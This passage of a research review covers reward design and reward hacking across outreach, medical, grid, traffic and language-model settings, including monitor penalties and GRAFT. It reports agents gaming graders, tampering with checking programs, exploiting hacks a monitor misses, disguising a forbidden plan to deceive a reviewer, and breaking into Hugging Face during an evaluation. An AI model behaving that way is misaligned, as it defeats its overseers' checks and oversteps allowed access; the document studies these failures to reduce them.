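Telling Gemini to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. Scoring the side effects reduced them by about two-thirds without reducing the benefit. This result somewhat overstates how well scoring works, because the rule selected rewards by the same distance that the researchers then used to judge them. Even so, a system seems much better at limiting a side effect that it measures than one that is only mentioned in its instructions.

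Favouring particular groups also lowered total engagement, by 6.2 percent when Gemini chose based on the request alone and by 3.9 percent when the fixed rule also scored total engagement.

### Side effects in treatment, power and traffic

Medical treatment has a similar problem, because keeping a patient alive is the main goal but not the only one. *medR* (2026) compares rewards for learning treatment policies from existing patient data. Rewards from a language model scored comparatively well on survival, as expected, because the researchers had made the total of those rewards reflect whether the patient died. They did badly on the other two measures, and *medR* suggests that the resulting policies may pursue "survival-at-all-costs" and ignore clinical efficiency and gaps in the data. Policies trained on hand-made rewards tended to give higher doses than policies trained on the paper's own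 reward, which includes a penalty for treatment.

These effects are easier to notice if researchers score them separately. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for sepsis. It uses a safety cost based mainly on high blood lactate, because the reward alone may not penalise dangerous states enough.

For electricity grids, the conflict is between cost and safe operation. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, trained an agent to set the output of generators. Its ordinary reward penalised both cost and violations of limits on voltage, line load and so on. The researchers then added a score from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which judged at intervals how safely the grid was running. In a third version, experts corrected scores that looked wrong. These are the results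 on two simulated grids, with 30 and 118 connection points:

| Source of the reward | Small grid: cost | Small grid: limits violated | Large grid: cost | Large grid: limits violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 577 | 7.41% | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| With the model's scores | 555 | 4.26% | 142,000 | 9.33% |
| With expert corrections | 613 | 2.53% | 178,000 | 8.29% |

The model's scores lowered both cost and violations, so they involved no trade-off on these measures. The experts' corrections reduced violations further, but raised costs by 10 percent on the small grid and 25 percent on the large one, compared with the model's scores alone. The experiment can't show whether having fewer violations justifies the higher costs. Tu and colleagues used a single random seed and didn't try an ordinary reward with heavier penalties, which might have achieved the same reduction without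 a language model.

In *Sim2Signal*, Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied traffic-signal control when the trade-off between goals changes after training. They trained simulated controllers on an ordinary reward, then scored them on hidden objectives weighted towards efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. They tried three automatic ways of adjusting the reward, none of which used a language model. Each method received only the total score of a trial run under the hidden objective.

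Only one of the three methods typically improved on the unadjusted controller. It estimated the hidden weights from those totals and kept the original policy as a fallback, so it could never end up worse. The other two had no fallback and typically did worse than the unadjusted controller. Part of the difficulty may be that the training simulator couldn't calculate carbon dioxide emissions or near-collisions, so no choice of weights could target them directly.

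### Who chooses the weights

The main argument for hand-written rewards in such systems is that people can see the trade-off and dispute it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a typical reward for heating and cooling, which combines a weighted energy cost with a weighted penalty for discomfort. If the weights are 1 per euro and 0.5 for each hour that a room is one degree too cold, the controller will spend up to 50 cents to prevent one such hour. Tenants who think that is too little can dispute the 0.5. Designers can also remove a goal from the trade-off by making it a constraint, as the review describes for indoor air quality.

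But the effects of a reward's weights aren't always obvious, even when the weights are visible. A reward of 1 for every engaged mother can favour one income group, although it looks neutral. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) simulated a programme similar to ARMMAN's in which half of the 800 mothers had high incomes. A policy that maximised the programme's own reward gave high-income mothers 78 percent of the calls. After a plain-language request to favour low-income mothers, their share rose from 22 to 75 percent, but the total benefit fell somewhat.

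Few health workers could have written a formula to do that. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) points out that turning nuanced advice into a precise reward can take a lot of effort and expertise. Automation can therefore give a say to people who would otherwise have to accept the programmers' choices.

The objection is that these people still don't choose the weights. Xiong and Tambe have a language model add a small bonus for certain mothers to the programme's existing reward, and they present it as an advantage that nobody has to specify a trade-off. In their theory, the system maximises

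$$\lambda\, U - (1-\lambda)\, C,$$

where $U$ is the programme's original measure of benefit and $C$ is the distance from the requested distribution of calls. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the process reaches a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that neither goal can improve without the other getting worse. But different values of $\lambda$ can lead to very different Pareto-optimal policies, and the proof simply assumes that the language model's reading of the request corresponds to one of them.

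Some of the missing numbers were in the published prompt, which sets a target of 50 percent of calls for the favoured group and suggests bonuses between −0.02 and +0.02. The low-income mothers' 75 percent was well above that target. In a published run that favoured older mothers, their share reached 53.3 percent in the first round. The automatic feedback recorded this as a success but still recommended a larger bonus "to reach 50% coverage". A health worker who had typed the request would have no reason to know about the target, the suggested bonuses or the feedback.

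A generated reward is also written down, often in a single line of code, but that helps only if someone checks it. In one example from Verma and colleagues, the request was to focus on young mothers, but the resulting reward multiplied the mother's state by characteristic number 7, which in the accompanying list is having completed the sixth to ninth grade at school. Anyone who compared the code with the list would notice the mistake, and a breakdown of the simulated results by age would probably reveal it too.

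Such breakdowns may be more useful to inspect than weights. A programme manager who can't judge whether an older mother should count 1.2 or 21 times as much can still compare an outcome of 36 and 70 engaged mothers with one of 45 and 55. Automation makes this comparison easier because it can generate and simulate many candidate rewards. The manager still has to choose, but the choice becomes explicit. Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to make their requests realistic, but neither they nor the researchers in the later studies of the programme asked mothers which distribution of calls they would accept.

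## Whether more capable designers and agents help or hurt

A better language model would probably avoid some of the mistakes in generated rewards, such as rewarding a mother's schooling when the request concerned her age. In gridworld tests by Wang and colleagues, stronger language models tended to write better first rewards. But agents are improving too, and a better agent may find a flaw that a weaker one missed.

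Suppose a reward contains $k$ exploitable flaws, and an agent finds each one independently with probability $p$. The chance that it finds at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| | Flaws in the reward | Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older designer, older agent | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Better designer, older agent | 3 | 2% | 6% |
| Older designer, better agent | 10 | 10% | 65% |
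| Better designer, better agent | 3 | 10% | 27% |

In this made-up case, the better designer leaves 70 percent fewer flaws, yet hacking becomes more common once the agent improves as well. The designer would have to leave only one flaw to bring the chance of hacking to 10 percent. Whether hacking becomes more or less common depends on numbers that benchmark scores don't provide. Wang and colleagues varied the designer and kept the learning algorithm fixed, while an older experiment did the reverse.

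### Larger networks under the same reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of different abilities on each reward. For every flawed reward they also defined a "true" one, which they used only to grade the agents.

In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In an epidemic model based on Austin, Texas, it tightens, loosens or leaves unchanged the social-distancing rules each day. In the third environment, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetic every five minutes, and in the last, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The main measure of ability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

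| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Counts health costs too little | no | no |
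| Epidemic | Leaves out political costs | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | no | no |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | yes | no |

Getting a weight wrong did harm in one case out of four, while measuring the wrong thing or omitting a goal did harm in four out of five. Nine rewards are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a language model that lists the right goals with slightly wrong weights is less dangerous than one that omits a goal.

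The clearest sudden change led to the same failure as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, where cars rewarded for average speed instead of short commutes blocked the on-ramps. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Only larger networks stopped cars on the ramp.

Some invented numbers show why this pays. Say there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the car merges, all 20 drive at 23 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25, and it waits for ten minutes:

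| | Average speed | Average commute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car merges | 23 m/s | 43 seconds |
| The car stops | $(19 \times 25 + 0)/20 = 23.75$ m/s | $(19 \times 40 + 600)/20 = 68$ seconds |

Of the 23 policies that Pan and colleagues could clearly label for this reward, 7 were problematic. The policy they treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units. The change may be abrupt because a car that merges very slowly probably holds up traffic more than one that merges briskly or not at all, which leaves no gradual path between the two behaviours. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to describe a similar turn within one training run, but here the change appeared between networks of different sizes, so someone who had tested only small networks would have had little warning.

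Increasing other kinds of ability could also lower the true reward. When the researchers rounded the cars' accelerations more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing for infections, which gives the epidemic policy better information, also slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it.

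Greater capability can also help. When the reward penalized shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the game itself. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

The diabetes case is harder to classify. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. They estimated that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. Whether patients see this as reward hacking or better care might depend on how easily they can afford insulin.

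Pan and colleagues then tried to catch bad policies automatically, by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. These are the chances that a bad policy got a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, for two versions of the same detector:

| | Average difference | Range of differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic, political costs left out | 60% | 88% |
| Traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 75% | 57% |

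Random guessing would give 50 percent. The better detector in one environment was the worse one in the other, and a designer without labelled policies couldn't have known which to use.

### Language-model agents in 2026

These networks were tiny by current standards and learned only from their reward. A language model has already learned a good deal about what people want before reinforcement learning begins, which could make it less likely to hack its reward.

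Çağatan and Zhao's text gridworlds give mixed evidence. One of their models, Qwen3-235B, comes in a version that answers directly and a version that reasons at length first. Neither version was told the aim:

| Gridworld | Direct: visible reward | Direct: hidden reward | Reasoning: visible reward | Reasoning: hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat race | −19.94 | −9.06 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
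| Absent supervisor | 22.49 | 5.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato watering | 5.01 | 5.01 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

In the boat race, the reasoning version inferred from the map that it should do laps. Telling the direct version to do laps raised its hidden reward only to 21.96, so the ability to infer the goal mattered more than an explicit instruction. In the tomato-watering task, however, the reasoning version earned more visible reward and less hidden reward, which is consistent with it making plants look watered.

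Çağatan and Zhao trained models on the visible reward and found that larger ones were no safer. The gap between the visible and hidden rewards widened across the whole range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They think the models' initial competence is partly responsible, because a model that can already collect nearby reward settles into doing so before trying the safer route. Prompts to explore, a bonus for varied actions and finer credit for individual steps all failed to fix this.

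*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports that their own frontier models hack rewards too. It also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for better training methods, and caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent). Ward and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-32B coding tasks with exploitable grading. It cheated on about 30 percent of them when the prompt told it to subvert the task, and on less than about 5 percent otherwise.

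Wording can matter even more than that. In a small test in November 2026, defining the phrase "your own ability" in the instructions cut a model's use of a chess engine from 20 of 20 attempts to 0 of 5. Five attempts are too few to show that the behaviour is gone, because a model that still used the engine 40 percent of the time would avoid it in all five attempts 8 percent of the time. But the drop is too large to be luck, and it suggests that the model had mostly been interpreting a vague instruction in a way that allowed it to use the engine. A fall in hacking from one model to the next therefore means little unless both models took the same test with the same instructions.

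### Penalties that favour undetected hacks

One remedy is to subtract reward whenever a monitor detects a hack during training, but this penalty makes any kinds of hack the monitor misses relatively more attractive to the agent.

Ward and colleagues built a harmless example in which a small language model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and using any of four filler words earns an unintended extra 0.1. A monitor recognises three of these words, and the model is penalised for using them. If the penalty is 0.5, for example, a correct answer earns 1 with no filler word, 0.6 with a recognised word and 1.1 with the fourth word. When trained with a penalty, the model came to use the fourth word consistently.

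One response is to build a monitor that is harder to fool. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two opponents against a fixed reward model. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores without being caught, and a classifier called the Auditor learns to catch it from the reward model's internal activations. A new language model then trains on

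$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how strict the gate is. With $\gamma = 1$, an exploit that scores 10 with $A = 0.1$ earns 1, and an honest answer that scores 6 with $A = 0.9$ earns 5.4. The formula only makes sense for positive scores. An exploit scoring −4 would earn −0.4, which is better than the −3.6 an honest answer with the same score would get.

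These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Answers that game the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the extra hacking without making the model worse at its tasks. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples worked less well, leaving 32.3 percent of coding answers gamed. Hacking also spread between tasks, since a Hacker trained only to game coding tasks became 22.5 percent more sycophantic.

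The new model still trains on the Auditor's judgements, so it can learn what the Auditor misses. Beigi and colleagues argue that a classifier that has faced an opponent trying to evade it can withstand ordinary training. Their argument seems right for sycophancy in these tests but is less convincing for code, where gaming remained almost five times as common as before training.

### Confining what the model learns from hacks

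Ward and colleagues keep the monitor out of the reward altogether. Their method, GRAFT, uses it only to decide which part of the network learns from each attempt:

1. The developers add two sets of new neurons throughout the network, one to keep and one to delete later. The original network stays fixed.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, training adjusts both sets.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training adjusts only the disposable set, with double the usual weight.
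4. In parallel, the network practises without the disposable set on similar tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.
5. After training, the developers delete the disposable set.

In the banana example, an answer earns 1.1 whether or not the monitor recognises its filler word, so the reward doesn't teach the model which word the monitor misses.

The main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to reach a target number using each given number once. The model also returned the program that checked its answer, so it could pass by tampering with that program. The monitor recognised one of three kinds of tampering.

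With a penalty, the kind of hacking the monitor recognised disappeared, but the model used another kind in about 26 percent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have measured no hacking. With GRAFT, the full network used the recognised kind in up to 38 percent of attempts, and deleting the disposable neurons reduced all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, the remaining network's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The sorting matters, because the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time when the researchers ignored the monitor and deleted one set of neurons.

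It is less clear why hacks that the monitor never flagged also disappeared. In the puzzles, the full network could already earn the whole reward with the kind of hack the monitor recognised, so it had little to gain from exploring other kinds. That can't explain all the results, because in some of the smaller tests the network kept producing unrecognised hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the disposable neurons may learn something general about hacking and also take up what is learned from unflagged attempts, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

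GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If the full network only hacks, training never reinforces the intended behaviour. Some useful skills may also end up in the neurons that the developers delete. Without step 4, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six small environments.

The researchers also chose settings in which a penalty was known to backfire, so the results don't show how often that happens in practice. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the models were small and the monitors simple.

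*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that needs no monitor. During training, it penalises changes in how the model represents the prompt, but not changes in its answers. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under ordinary training.

### Automated safety researchers

Better language models could also help by designing remedies, not just rewards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent reads earlier results, proposes a training method and tests it in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Each team works for up to 48 hours.

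This is a design loop like Eureka's, with safety benchmarks in place of the fitness function, and it carries the same risk that the agents will exploit the measure. To reduce that risk, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and scored methods by the geometric mean of their improvements. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 40 percent but score zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely.

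The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Reward searches may have the same problem, because they commonly rank their candidates by a single $F$.

The agents also beat people, though under unequal conditions. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven failures. The best automated method outperformed the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

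In 26 of the 39 detected cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. A reward search that trains each candidate once and keeps the highest scorer benefits from luck in much the same way, though this isn't called cheating. In other cases, agents imitated the benchmarks' format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents it checked, so it may have missed some cheating.

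Language models that do well on measurable failures may still be poor at judging which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

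Part of reward design is measurable, such as adjusting a formula until a robot runs at 2 metres per second, and automated designers are good at it. Another part, such as deciding that high torque is a hazard, comes before any measurement. In DrEureka, a person listed the hazards, and GPT-4's reward left out those the person hadn't mentioned. The TASTE scores are only indirect evidence that people should keep doing this second part, because judging research proposals is a different task from listing a robot's hazards.

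### Upgrading a robot or vehicle

The experiments by Pan and colleagues bear most directly on machines, although they too were simulated. A reward that is safe with one policy network may not be safe with a larger one, or with finer control or better sensors. An engineer who upgrades any of these should repeat the checks on the reward, even if the reward is unchanged. If the new policy earns more reward than the old one but does worse on a measure not used in training, the upgrade has probably exposed a flaw in the reward.

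The problem with penalties could also carry over. Suppose a care robot loses reward whenever a camera shows it pressing too hard. It can then press too hard wherever the camera has no view without losing reward. Automated reward search can also favor undetected hacks, even when the reward contains no penalty. Imagine 20 of 100 candidate rewards produce hacks that a detector catches, and 5 produce hacks that it misses. Discarding the 20 lowers the share of hacking policies from 25 to about 6 percent. But if hacking policies outscore the others, the search will still pick one of the 5.

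The rates from language models don't apply to walking robots, which usually can't edit the program that grades them and have no ambiguous instructions to interpret. GRAFT may also work less well on a robot. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about cheating, so deleting what it learned from one kind of hack might weaken others. A network that controls legs has no general concept of cheating. Dragging a hip along the ground and bouncing at low speed have little in common as movements, so removing the first might leave the second untouched.

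Automated researchers would also work more slowly on hardware. If each of 150 methods needed 20 one-minute trials on a real robot, testing them would take 50 hours, not counting resets and repairs. Designers would therefore do most of their selection in simulation, where a more capable agent is better at exploiting errors in the simulated physics.
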